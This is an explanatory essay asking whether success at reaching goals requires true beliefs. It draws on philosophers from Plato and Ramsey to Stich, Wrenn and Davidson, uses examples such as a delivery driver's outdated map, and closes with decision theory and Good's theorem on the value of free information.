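# Does Intelligence, Understood as Success in Reaching Goals, Require True Beliefs?

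## The question and the ideas it needs

Many writers define intelligence as skill at reaching goals. This definition leaves open whether an agent with that skill (a person, an animal, a firm or a machine) must also have true beliefs about the world, or could do just as well with false beliefs or none.

A delivery driver works from an old map. The map is right about the dozen streets on the daily round but wrong about much of the rest of the town. It shows a through road where there is now a dead end, and a blank patch where there is now a housing estate. For years the parcels arrive on time, and anyone who judged the driver by results would find nothing to correct. Then the council closes a road on the round. The driver turns off into streets that are wrong on the map, meets the dead end, and delivers the parcels late.

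The map was as wrong the morning before the closure as the morning after, and only the driver's need for it changed. So it is hard to say whether the driver needed true beliefs to be good at the job without specifying which beliefs and what "good at the job" covers.

### Goals, means and success

A goal, or end, is what an agent tries to bring about, which here is a parcel at the right door. A means is something the agent does that helps to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes several kinds of help. A means can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes a room to light up. It can be part of the end, as playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. It can also meet a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it. Finally, a means can merely raise the chance of the end, as most interesting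 actions do.

Means-end success is getting what one aims at by choosing actions that bring it about. A windfall, such as a neighbour happening to drop off a parcel one wanted, doesn't count. Intelligence in the means-end sense is the capacity for this kind of success, whatever the goals are, good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who wants to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it; there is nothing wrong with his choice of means. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper on what future machines might want, suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" as better names for much the same capacity.

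### Beliefs, credences and accuracy

In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. It need not involve reflection. Someone at a desk believes that the coffee mug is still on it without thinking about the mug. The link to action matters most for the present question, so "belief" here means a state that represents the world as being some way and, together with a goal, guides action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the typical pattern, in which an agent believes that doing A would lead to E, wants E, has no overriding contrary desire, and so forms an intention to do A.

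A belief is true if the world is the way the belief represents it, whether or not anyone can check. If a coin lands heads and then rolls down a drain, the belief that it landed heads is still true.

Some beliefs bear on action directly and others only at a distance. "Turning left at the bakery will get me to the chemist" is a means-end belief, a belief that doing a certain thing will bring about a certain result. "Mill Lane is one-way" is a background belief, which affects what the driver does only through the means-end beliefs that the driver draws from it. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) uses this division to lay out the usual case for thinking that truth is useful, a case that the paper goes on to attack. It has two steps:

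- If you believe that doing A will accomplish E, the belief is true, and you do A, then you will accomplish E.
- If you infer a means-end belief from true background beliefs, and your reasoning never leads from truths to a falsehood, the means-end belief is true as well.

The first step is nearly a tautology, but it assumes that you actually do A. Suppose someone with a headache correctly believes that aspirin would relieve it and swallows a pill from the aspirin bottle, which a prankster has filled with sugar pills. The headache stays, even though the belief was true. A darts player may be right that a bull's-eye would make the crowd cheer, but still miss the board. A true means-end belief does not guarantee success even once, because people sometimes fail to do what they set out to do.

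Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are written as probabilities between 0 and 1. A driver who is 80 per cent confident that a bridge is open has a credence of 0.8 that it is. Credences between 0 and 1 are not true or false, but they can be closer to the facts or further from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a standard way to measure this, which gives a true proposition the value 1 and a false one the value 0, then measures how far the credence is from that value. The driver's credence is off by 0.2 if the bridge is open and by 0.8 if it is shut. A more cautious driver with a credence of 0.5 is off by 0.5 either way.

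Accuracy is how close a belief, credence or model comes to the facts, and truth is the limiting case. A driver who expects a trip to take exactly twenty minutes, when it takes twenty-one, has a false belief that is still useful. Showing that successful agents hold beliefs that are false in this way therefore establishes little.

An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before it sees any evidence. On the standard account, an agent that receives evidence sets its credence to zero in every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up its other credences in proportion. Two agents can follow this rule perfectly and still draw very different conclusions from the same evidence, because they started with different priors. For example, two new drivers may each find the bridge open on a hundred mornings. One grows more confident that it will be open tomorrow, while the other, who began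 by thinking that bridges need regular repairs, grows more confident that a closure is due.

### False beliefs, missing beliefs and knowledge

The old map leaves the driver without a true belief in two ways that are easy to confuse. It gives the driver a false belief where it wrongly shows a through road, and no belief where it is blank.

*Ignorance a philosophical study*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher Rik Peels's 2023 book of that name, describes his finer division of ignorance into six kinds. Peels treats ignorance as the absence of true belief. Suppose Mill Lane is a dead end. A driver might disbelieve this, suspend judgment about it, or not yet have decided. A driver who has never considered it might agree at once if it came up, need more evidence first, or lack the concepts needed to think about it. Only the driver who disbelieves it has a false belief.

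These failures affect action differently. A driver with the false belief enters the lane at full speed. A driver who has suspended judgment can stop and ask someone, or take the longer way round to be safe. A driver who has never considered the matter has nothing to prompt either precaution. So "an intelligent agent must believe the truth" could mean that the agent must have true beliefs, or that it must have no false ones. An agent with no beliefs would meet only the second requirement.

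Knowledge requires more than true belief. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but hardly anyone would say that he knew. A traditional analysis therefore also requires adequate support for the belief, but most philosophers now think that even this is not enough. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a counterexample around the year 770. Travellers looking for water on a hot day see a mirage and take it for water, but when they reach the spot they find water there, under a rock. They had arguably good grounds for their belief, but it was true only by luck.

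The question is about whether an agent's beliefs are true and accurate. Whether they count as knowledge matters only when luck is involved, since an agent that is right by luck may well be wrong the next time.

### Policies, world models and regret

People who study artificial agents often describe them without using the word "belief". They start from a policy, a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a function that takes everything that has happened so far, together with a goal, and returns the next action. "Left at the bakery, then the third door" is a small piece of a policy. The definition is the same whether the directions came from a map, from habit, or from a note someone else left.

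A world model is information in an agent from which one can predict what its actions would lead to. Richens and colleagues define it precisely, starting from the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A world model is any set of estimates of these probabilities whose errors all stay within some stated bound. Knowing the current state of the environment is not enough, since a driver could know where every van in town is at this moment and still have no idea where turning left leads. A world model may also be less than a belief, because the definition requires the agent to contain the information but not to consult it.

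Regret is how far an agent's results fall short of the best possible results. Richens and colleagues use a close relative of it, the failure rate, written δ. An agent with failure rate δ satisfies

(agent's probability of reaching the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability that any policy could achieve)

for every goal in some set. If the best possible driver would deliver on time with probability 0.9, a driver with a δ of 0.1 must manage at least 0.81. In a snowstorm, where nobody could do better than 0.3, a driver who manages 0.3 has no regret at all. The measure thus separates poor choices from a hard world.

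It also covers choices between different means. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must deal with a broken machine by either repairing it step by step or finding an engineer. Fetching an engineer is the better plan if the repair is difficult, but it may not be if engineers are scarce. The score depends only on how likely the robot is to succeed by either means, compared with the best possible robot. It doesn't require the robot to have beliefs or to be rational in any further sense.

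### Four readings of the question

"Does intelligence require true beliefs?" can mean at least four things:

1. Does a single success require a true belief?
2. Does reliable success at one goal require true beliefs?
3. Does success across many goals, under changing conditions, require them?
4. Does very high capability guarantee accurate beliefs about everything?

A good deal of disagreement comes from answering one of these and drawing conclusions about another.

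Single successes that involve a false belief are easy to find. The best-known case comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, and *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* retells it. Harry's plane leaves at 7:45 and will crash. If he believes the true departure time, he boards and dies, but if he falsely believes that the plane leaves at 8:45, he misses it and lives. This is a less clear example of success than it seems, because Harry was trying to catch the plane and failed. He survived without choosing anything as a means to survival. Dharmottara's travellers did get what they wanted by walking towards it, but the belief they acted on, that walking to that spot would bring them to water, was true. Their mistake was in a background belief about what they were seeing.

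In a cleaner case, a slip cancels the effect of a false means-end belief. Suppose the driver wrongly believes that turning into Mill Lane leads to the chemist, but misreads a sign, turns into Church Lane instead, and arrives at the chemist. This seems enough to answer "no" to the single-success question.

If every single success required a true belief, then reliable success and success across many goals would require true beliefs too. But showing that one success didn't require a true belief doesn't settle whether reliable or broad success does. Believing that his flight leaves an hour later than it does saves Harry once. Over a lifetime of flights, the same error would make him miss nearly all of them, and nearly all of them would have landed safely.

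In *The Contours of Control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd makes the difference between a success and a capacity precise. Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. To measure Frankie's control, Shepherd holds Frankie's intention fixed and varies the circumstances. The ball comes in a mile an hour faster, or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles are a little more tired. The share of these cases in which he still hits a home run is presumably close to nil, so his one home run is no evidence against the claim that a good batter needs to see the ball. Bill, by contrast, has some control over where his dart goes. He throws at a bull's-eye in a hundred different circumstances, hitting it 11 times, landing within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. These counts measure his control at each standard of precision.

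An answer for reliable success at one goal would not settle the question for many goals. The delivery driver was reliable for years with a mostly wrong map because the round used only a dozen of its streets. If the driver had a new address every day and roads closed at random, the driver would need far more of the map. How much more, and whether the driver could rely on something other than a map, are further questions. Even if broad success did require many true beliefs, it would not follow that a supremely capable agent is right about everything, including matters that have no bearing on its goals.

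### What counts as success, and what counts as a belief

The answer depends partly on what "success" means. In this report, it means getting the intended result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin. The action makes sense given the drinker's beliefs, but it fails because one of them is false. If success meant only acting sensibly given one's beliefs, it would not require them to be true, and the question would already be answered.

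We still have to choose which conditions to include and which of an agent's goals to score. Shepherd asks for a large and well-chosen set of circumstances, but deciding which circumstances to include takes judgment. The driver's old map is good enough if we score only ordinary mornings, but not if we include mornings with road closures. The choice of goal matters too, since Harry, with the same false belief, fails to catch the plane but succeeds in staying alive. Some goals also have truth built into them. An agent that aims to find out what killed the dinosaurs cannot succeed while believing the wrong answer, so a "yes" that rests on goals of that kind is trivial.

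The choice of a theory of belief matters at least as much. On representational accounts, an agent believes that the lane is open only if something inside it represents the lane as open and plays the right part in its thinking. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), which favours a rival account, describes this as probably the dominant view among academic philosophers. On such a view, an agent can succeed without any relevant beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets. Magnetic north tends downward in the northern hemisphere, so the bacteria there follow the field into deep water, away from the surface oxygen that would poison them. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but the bacteria do not have full-fledged beliefs because they lack a rich enough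 set of representational systems and cannot learn by association. He thought that exactly where to draw the line was a question of terminology.

Representationalists also disagree about the format of beliefs, which affects how far an error spreads. If beliefs are like sentences, a false one about Mill Lane can be isolated and harmless until someone reasons from it. If they are like maps, moving one street changes its distance from every other street, so a mistake about a road the driver never uses may distort how the map represents the roads the driver does use.

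Dispositional accounts define belief in terms of behaviour instead. Believing that the lane is open means being disposed to act as though it is, for example by saying so when asked, relying on it in making plans, and showing surprise on finding it shut. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, and assuming that it acts rationally on the belief, captures the pattern in its behaviour. Dennett accepted that, on this view, a good enough chess machine would have beliefs. These accounts build in a closer link between success and true belief. Someone who watches the driver reach the right door every morning will find it simplest to attribute true beliefs about the way there, even if the driver works purely from habit and could not draw the route. A representationalist would not agree without knowing what is in the driver's head.

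## True belief as what makes action succeed: Plato, Ramsey and their critics

Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924) contains an early answer to the question. Socrates compares a guide who knows the road to the town of Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. He claims that the second guide will lead people there just as well.

Meno objects that someone with knowledge will always hit on the right way, whereas someone with right opinion will do so only sometimes. Socrates replies that a person with right opinion will go right for as long as the opinion stays right. But he says such opinions are hard to keep, and compares them to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless somebody tied them down. A person ties down an opinion by working out why it is true.

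So on a single journey, a guide with a true belief does just as well without reasons for it. Reasons may matter on the next journey, when a confident stranger recommends the other road and a guide without them is persuaded to take it.

Plato assumes that only knowledge and true opinion guide people rightly. Socrates excludes luck because, he says, what happens by chance doesn't happen through human guidance. But he doesn't consider that habit might also guide people rightly, as when a mule that has walked to Larissa every market day for years leads a party there. He also doesn't explain why a true opinion should lead to success.

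### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's guarantee

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey offered an explanation in his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). He imagines a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that this is a belief about poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and not otherwise. If they are harmless, the chicken is just missing meals. More generally, a set of actions might count as a belief that p, where p is any statement, if p is necessary and sufficient for those actions to be useful.

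For Ramsey, to call a statement true is just to make the statement again, so his proposal doesn't define truth as usefulness. Usefulness determines what the chicken's belief is about, but whether that belief is true depends on the caterpillars. Ramsey also limited the proposal to beliefs like the chicken's. About beliefs that people put into words, he made the weaker claim that the effects of believing what is so are "more often satisfactory" than those of believing the opposite.

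In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte turned the suggestion into a general theory called success semantics. On Whyte's version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it would cause will fulfil the desires behind them, no matter what those desires are. Suppose you believe that a flask contains water. If you are thirsty, you drink from it, and if you want to put out a small fire, you empty it over the flames. The same fact, that the flask contains water, makes both actions work.

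Whyte and his defenders say that a belief must be true for all the actions that could follow from it to succeed, so one lucky success doesn't refute their claim. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, describes someone who thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but who catches it because their watch is an hour fast. The two errors cancel out, but if this person told a friend with an accurate watch to come at five, the friend would miss the train.

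The theory also needs an account of what it takes to fulfil a desire. Whyte proposed that a basic desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. But someone who wants real cherries may be content with imitations they mistake for real ones, and go back to the same stall. By Whyte's test, this person's desire was fulfilled even though the cherries were fake. Whyte responded by asking what would still satisfy the person if their senses were sharper. Critics replied that we can't tell which improvements are relevant without already knowing what the person wants. An agent with a false belief may therefore count as successful if we measure success by its satisfaction, but not if we measure it by whether the agent got what it wanted.

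### Obstacles nobody thought of

Whyte's claim that a true belief guarantees success fails, partly because people act on many beliefs at once. If I'm right that the cookies are in the cupboard but wrong about where the cupboard is, I won't get any cookies. Defenders reply that we can separate the beliefs by a method like solving simultaneous equations. The belief about the cookies helps produce many different actions, each time combined with different beliefs, and its truth condition is the part that stays the same. This seems reasonable if there aren't too many other beliefs.

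In 1994 the philosopher Robert Brandom raised the harder problem that ignorance can make an action fail just as error can. Suppose I'm right about the cookies, the cupboard and the kitchen, but it never occurred to me that someone might have locked the cupboard, and someone has. I have no false belief, and I still get no cookies. The philosopher John Perry's example was gravity. If you reach for a glass of water on the moon, the water may fly all over your face. It is hard to believe that everyone who picks up a glass on Earth has a belief about the strength of gravity.

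Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, argues that this belief can't do the job, whichever way we define it:

- Suppose it is the belief that we need in order to be motivated to act. To be motivated, I only need to think that I have some chance of succeeding, and I can be right about that and still fail.
- Suppose instead that it is whatever belief would, if true, complete the guarantee. Then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and the theory is empty.

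González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of emptiness is too quick, because we can still learn something by comparing different actions. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. Rotten pasta would spoil an attempt to cook with the water but not an attempt to calibrate a thermometer, so we can tell that fresh pasta isn't part of what the belief is about. We can rule out the absence of salt in the same way, since salt would spoil only the calibration. His objection is that other obstacles, such as very low air pressure or somebody knocking over the pot, would spoil both. However many actions we compare, they may all share another obstacle, and we would have to count its absence as part of what the cook believes.

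Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey’s Principle Re-Situated*, defend the guarantee by comparing action with perception. When I look out of the window and see rain, I am in a position to know that my eyes are working, even though I haven't thought about them. Similarly, when I pick up a glass, I am in a position to know that it wasn't stuck to the table. So an agent who acts successfully has implicit knowledge that there were no obstacles, without having to think about each one. González de Prado Salas points out that this covers successful actions, while the problem was about failed ones. If the glass is stuck, my attempt to lift it gives me no grounds for thinking that it was free, so there is no false implicit belief to explain the failure. I think this reply is decisive.

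Dokic and Engel also restrict the principle to full beliefs. If I stay at home because my credence in rain is 0.5, neither rain nor dry weather is what makes staying at home a success. They argue that a belief's content has to come before its degree, since we can't give a belief a degree without knowing what it is about. That may be right, but the restriction means that the guarantee does not apply directly to most decisions, which people make without being sure.

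Simon Blackburn gave up the claim that true beliefs guarantee success and kept a weaker link. On his account, a name in someone's thinking refers to a thing if, when actions that draw on the name succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. True beliefs can then lead to failure, but non-accidental success depends on the world being as the agent takes it to be. This is much closer to the claim that intelligence requires truth. González de Prado Salas raises the same difficulty as before. A bird catches insects partly because of where the insects are, but also because the air is dense enough to fly in, and we need a principled way to exclude the air from what the bird represents. He doubts that there is one, though he doesn't present this argument as conclusive.

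Nanay weakens the link between truth and success in a different way. He considers only the mental states that immediately guide a movement, such as the one that sets the direction and width of your grip when you reach for an apple. Getting these right doesn't guarantee success, because the apple might explode, but it makes success more likely whatever your other mental states are.

Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs. People who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left miss at first and then learn to hit the basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn. Nanay holds that their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same during this relearning, so something else must be changing. He also cites an experiment with poker chips. A chip surrounded by small chips looks larger than an identical chip surrounded by large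 ones, but when people reach for it, the illusion hardly affects their grip. Other researchers have questioned the conditions of that experiment. If the result holds up, people can have a false belief about a chip's size and still reliably pick it up, because a more accurate estimate guides their hand. On the broad definition of belief used so far, that estimate is also a belief, so these people have two conflicting beliefs.

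González de Prado Salas objects that raising the chance of success is too weak a test to fix what a state represents. A frog snapping its tongue at a fly is more likely to catch it if the fly is where the frog is aiming, but also if the fly is anywhere in the same hemisphere. If we instead pick the condition that improves the frog's chances most, we have to include the absence of wind and falling leaves. I think this is a serious problem for a theory of what frogs represent, but it doesn't undermine the claim that frogs catch more flies when they are right about where the flies are.

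### The two-step argument and its leaks

The usual argument that true beliefs are useful has the two steps set out earlier. True means-end beliefs bring success when we act on them, and true background beliefs lead to true means-end beliefs. This argument doesn't need any theory of what gives beliefs their content. Chase Wrenn, in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, finds versions of it in Alvin Goldman, Hilary Kornblith, Paul Horwich and probably Michael Lynch.

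The first step can fail because people don't always manage to do what they set out to do, as with the sugar pills in the aspirin bottle. Many of Brandom's obstacles work the same way. My belief that opening the cupboard would get me the cookies may be true even though I can't open it. I also have to act on the belief, since someone who rightly thinks that running would catch the bus will still miss it if they stay on the bench.

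True background beliefs don't guarantee true means-end beliefs, because nobody's reasoning is perfect. Wrenn points out that people have to reach conclusions in real time, often from premises that aren't all true. Small error rates add up. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a 95 per cent chance of preserving truth, and any slip leaves you with a falsehood, the chance that the conclusion is still true after ten steps is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent.

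False background beliefs can also lead to true means-end beliefs. Many cooks have wrongly believed that searing a steak seals in the juices, and concluded that searing makes a better steak. That conclusion is true, because searing improves the flavour, so a cook who acts on it will do well with every steak. The false belief causes failure only when the cook relies on searing for a different goal, such as keeping a large roast moist.

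So an agent can succeed reliably without a true background belief, as long as its goal stays the same. A true belief generally matters more to an agent that must keep working out new means to new ends, because a false belief that happens to give the right answer for one goal has no particular tendency to give the right answer for the next. Still, some false beliefs could be harmless across a very wide range of goals.

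### Stich's alternatives to truth

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), the philosopher Stephen Stich questions whether we should want our beliefs to be true. Suppose a genie offered to change how people reason so that they ended up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich thinks that most people, once they saw clearly what truth is, wouldn't find this offer especially tempting.

Stich starts by assuming that a belief is a state of the brain. It counts as true or false only because we have a way of matching brain states to claims about the world. Our way matches the belief that someone expresses as "Thales drank water" to the claim that a certain ancient sage drank H2O. A different scheme could match it to the claim that he drank either H2O or XYZ, where XYZ is an imaginary substance. A belief that is correct under this scheme has a property similar to truth but not identical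 to it. There are endless properties of this kind, and Stich thinks we use truth rather than one of the others largely because of cultural and historical accident.

Some alternatives to our scheme for deciding which beliefs count as right would serve us better. Stich gives the example of Harry, whose 7:45 plane is going to crash. Suppose another scheme matches ours except that it swaps two beliefs, so that the belief we would describe as "my plane leaves at 8:45" counts as right when the plane leaves at 7:45. Beliefs that count as right on this scheme can be called A-true. Harry catches the plane and dies if his beliefs are true, but misses it and lives if they are A-true. Nearly all true beliefs are also A-true, so he would lose almost nothing by having A-true beliefs instead.

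Wrenn replies that this doesn't show truth is useless. A moped can be a good way to get to work even if there are faster ways.

The example also leaves out the best option. If Harry had known both that the plane would leave at 7:45 and that it would crash, he would have stayed at home, and he could have warned the other passengers. His true belief about the departure time was fatal only because he lacked the true belief about the crash. Nor could anyone have designed the A-true scheme for Harry's benefit without knowing about the crash, and anyone who knew could have told him. The example shows that gaining one true belief can make things worse for someone who lacks others, but it doesn't show that an agent could do better in general by aiming at something other than truth.

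Barry Loewer, a philosopher who defends the value of true belief against Stich, notes that much is at stake, including the view that scientists ought to look for true theories. The stakes are a reason to examine Stich's argument carefully, but not to reject it.

But Stich has a point about evidence. If there is no XYZ anywhere near us, every action that works when a glass contains H2O fits a belief about "H2O or XYZ" just as well as a belief about H2O. We can't infer from an agent's record of success that its beliefs are true, rather than having some other property that coincides with truth everywhere the agent has been.

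### Does truth cause success?

Wrenn uses the same family of properties to argue that truth never has instrumental value, that is, value as a means to something else. He accepts that many useful beliefs, perhaps even most, are true, but denies that their truth makes them useful. Suppose that one brand of hammer is blue and sturdy and another is yellow and fragile. The blue hammers are better for driving nails, but not because of their colour. Sturdiness "screens off" colour, meaning that once you know a hammer is sturdy, learning that it is blue does not help you predict how well it will work.

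Wrenn then looks for something that screens off truth. Call a means-end belief helpful if acting on it would in fact achieve its goal. The belief that aspirin will relieve your headache is true but unhelpful if the bottle contains sugar pills. Some false beliefs are helpful, because the person would bungle the plan and get the right result. Since acting on a helpful belief always works,

P(success | true and helpful) = P(success | helpful) = 1.

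Wrenn argues that if we already know a belief is helpful, learning that it is also true doesn't change the probability of success. He concludes that truth no more explains the success than a hammer's colour explains why it drives a nail. He extends the argument to background beliefs by considering which sets of premises would in fact lead a person to a true or helpful conclusion.

The trouble is that the same argument works against sturdiness. Call a hammer effective if using it would in fact drive the nail in. Then

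P(nail goes in | sturdy and effective) = P(nail goes in | effective) = 1,

so sturdiness doesn't matter either, which contradicts Wrenn's own example. You can do this to any cause you like, by defining a property that has the effect built into it.

Wrenn anticipates the complaint that helpfulness is an artificial property. He replies that truth is no less artificial, because the relations that connect our beliefs to their subjects, such as water and prime numbers, have little in common. He may be right, but the main problem is that helpfulness screens off truth because success is part of its definition. A less artificial property with success in its definition would do the same.

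Even if the argument worked, it would leave open whether intelligence requires true beliefs. Wrenn allows that truth might be a good sign that a belief is helpful, and he treats it as an empirical question whether seeking true beliefs is the best way to get helpful ones. It could still be that every agent that succeeds broadly and reliably has mostly true beliefs.

Philosophers also dispute whether we need the word "true" to explain success. Hilary Putnam objected in 1978 that deflationists, who think there is little more to truth than the use of the word, can't account for the connection between truth and success. Horwich replied by rephrasing the explanations without the word. For example, Ann reached the chemist because she believed that Church Lane leads there, and Church Lane does lead there. Critics complain that such paraphrases lose the generality of the original explanation, according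 to *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* (Wrenn, 2021). With or without the word "true", the explanation relies on Ann being right about where the street leads.

### Assigning beliefs to make sense of behaviour

The interpretationist philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett tied belief to success differently, holding that people have whatever beliefs best make sense of their behaviour.

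Davidson started with an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can see what the speaker does, and which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances, but knows neither what the sentences mean nor what the speaker believes. To work out either, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about their surroundings. If the speaker accepts a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining. The interpreter could suppose instead that it means the sun is shining and that the speaker is wrong every time, but then nothing would connect the sentence to the sun.

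Davidson also argued that error requires a background of true beliefs. If someone has almost no true beliefs about the Earth, it is unclear whether their mistaken belief is about the Earth at all.

Dennett's method is to work out what an agent ought to believe, given its senses, surroundings and purposes, and then predict that it will do whatever would serve those purposes if the beliefs were true. We attribute false beliefs when there is a particular explanation of how the agent went wrong, such as an illusion or a lie.

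It is hard to describe an agent that reaches all kinds of goals with mostly false beliefs. Suppose a woman walks to the chemist, the bank and the station, taking detours when a street is closed. To say that she believes the chemist is to the north when it is to the south, you would have to explain why she walks south, perhaps by adding that she also confuses north and south. You would need similar explanations for the bank, the station and every detour. The more she succeeds, the more compensating errors you have to add, and it is simpler to say that she knows her way around. If having a belief just means that the best account of your behaviour includes it, then widespread success with mostly false beliefs is close to impossible by definition.

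That would settle the matter for broad success, provided that we accept the theory and that the agent has beliefs at all. It leaves room for particular mistakes, even large ones, and says little about beliefs that don't affect what the agent does, like the delivery driver's map of streets the driver never enters. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also fit the same behaviour, so several equally good interpretations may disagree about which beliefs are true. Another problem is that the interpreter may be wrong, and a speaker interpreted as sharing the interpreter's mistaken beliefs would be wrong too. Davidson responded by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and would still have to find the speaker mostly right.

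If true belief is linked to success by definition, it may also explain success less well than it seems to. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that theories like Ramsey's tie the content of beliefs so closely to success that content can no longer explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends such theories and argues that what an agent represents can still help explain why it succeeds. This objection to Ramsey's theory seems strongest when success is our only evidence for the beliefs. If we credit the driver with true beliefs about the round only because the parcels arrive, we learn nothing new about why they arrive or what the driver will do when the council closes a road.

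## What accuracy is worth to a decision maker or a controller: 1954 to 1991

The guarantee that Whyte was looking for covers only full belief, but people seldom act on certainties. Decision theory covers choices that people make while unsure, and it lets us measure how much worse a wrong credence makes those choices.

The standard version comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes its parts. States are ways the world might be that the agent can't control, such as rain this afternoon. Outcomes are what the agent cares about, such as getting wet, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts are coherent in certain ways chooses as if it had a credence in each state and a utility for each outcome (a number for how much it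 wants that outcome), and picked the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each state.

One of Savage's conditions is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. None of them concerns what the world is actually like. A person who expects rain every morning in the Sahara, and so carries an umbrella needlessly, can satisfy them all and be rational by Savage's standard.

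### The price of a wrong credence

Suppose it rains on one morning in five and you can't tell which, so the probability of rain is 0.2. Carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1, in any units, and getting wet is a loss of 4. If you leave the umbrella at home, your expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If you take it, your loss is 1 whether or not it rains, so leaving it at home is the better choice.

You can make the best choice here with the wrong credence. If your credence in rain is c, you expect to lose 4c by leaving the umbrella, so you take it only if c is above 0.25. Someone who is certain that it won't rain does as well as someone who knows the true probability. Someone with a credence of 0.5 takes the umbrella and loses 1 instead of an average of 0.8, which is 0.2 worse each morning, and someone with a credence of 0.99 does no worse than that.

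A less accurate credence can even lead to a better decision than a more accurate one. A credence of 0.26 is only 0.06 away from the true probability of 0.2, but it makes you take the umbrella when leaving it at home is the better choice. With a credence of 0, which is more than three times as far off, you leave it at home.

This tolerance disappears when the decisions vary. If you are wearing a suit and getting wet would cost 10, you should take the umbrella whenever your credence in rain is above 0.1. The person who is certain of dry weather now leaves it at home, at an expected cost of 2 instead of 1. To see the general pattern, let getting wet cost 1 and let the cost t of carrying the umbrella vary evenly between 0 and 1. If the true probability is p and your credence is c, you choose wrongly whenever t falls between them, and each wrong choice costs you the distance between t and p. Averaged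 over all values of t, the loss is

(c − p)² / 2.

With c = 0.5 and p = 0.2, that is 0.045. Every error now causes some loss, but small errors cause very little, and halving an error cuts the loss to a quarter.

### Good's theorem on free information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer to act on more evidence. He was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything you know, including that. On the view Ayer was attacking, both probabilities are correct, and it is unclear why you should base your bet on the second.

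The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that an agent which maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. For each act j and each possible result k of the observation, let f(j, k) be the probability of that result times the expected utility of the act given that result. Here are the numbers for the umbrella when the observation is a perfect weather forecast:

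| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Take the umbrella | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Best act in each column | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Without the forecast, you have to pick one row for every column, and the best row gives −0.8. With the forecast, you can pick the better entry in each column, which gives −0.2, so the forecast is worth 0.6.

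The same reasoning works for any table. Take the act that is best without the observation. In each column, the best entry is at least as high as the entry for that act. Adding up the columns gives

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

which is the theorem. In plain terms, someone who has looked at the forecast can still do what they would have done anyway. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the observation shows. A forecaster who is right 55 per cent of the time, in wet and dry weather alike, is worth nothing to you here, because a forecast of rain would raise your credence only from 0.2 to about 0.23, and you would still leave the umbrella.

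Savage proved this before Good did, in his 1954 book. Ramsey had reached the result before he died in 1930, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Torsell also counts the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published two related arguments in 1931, among Good's predecessors.

One of Hosiasson's arguments shows that a bettor with more evidence will actually win at least as much over a series of bets, but it assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies. The other drops this assumption and shows only that the bettor's expected winnings, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, are at least as high. Good's theorem is also about what the agent expects, and doesn't show that the agent will actually do at least as well.

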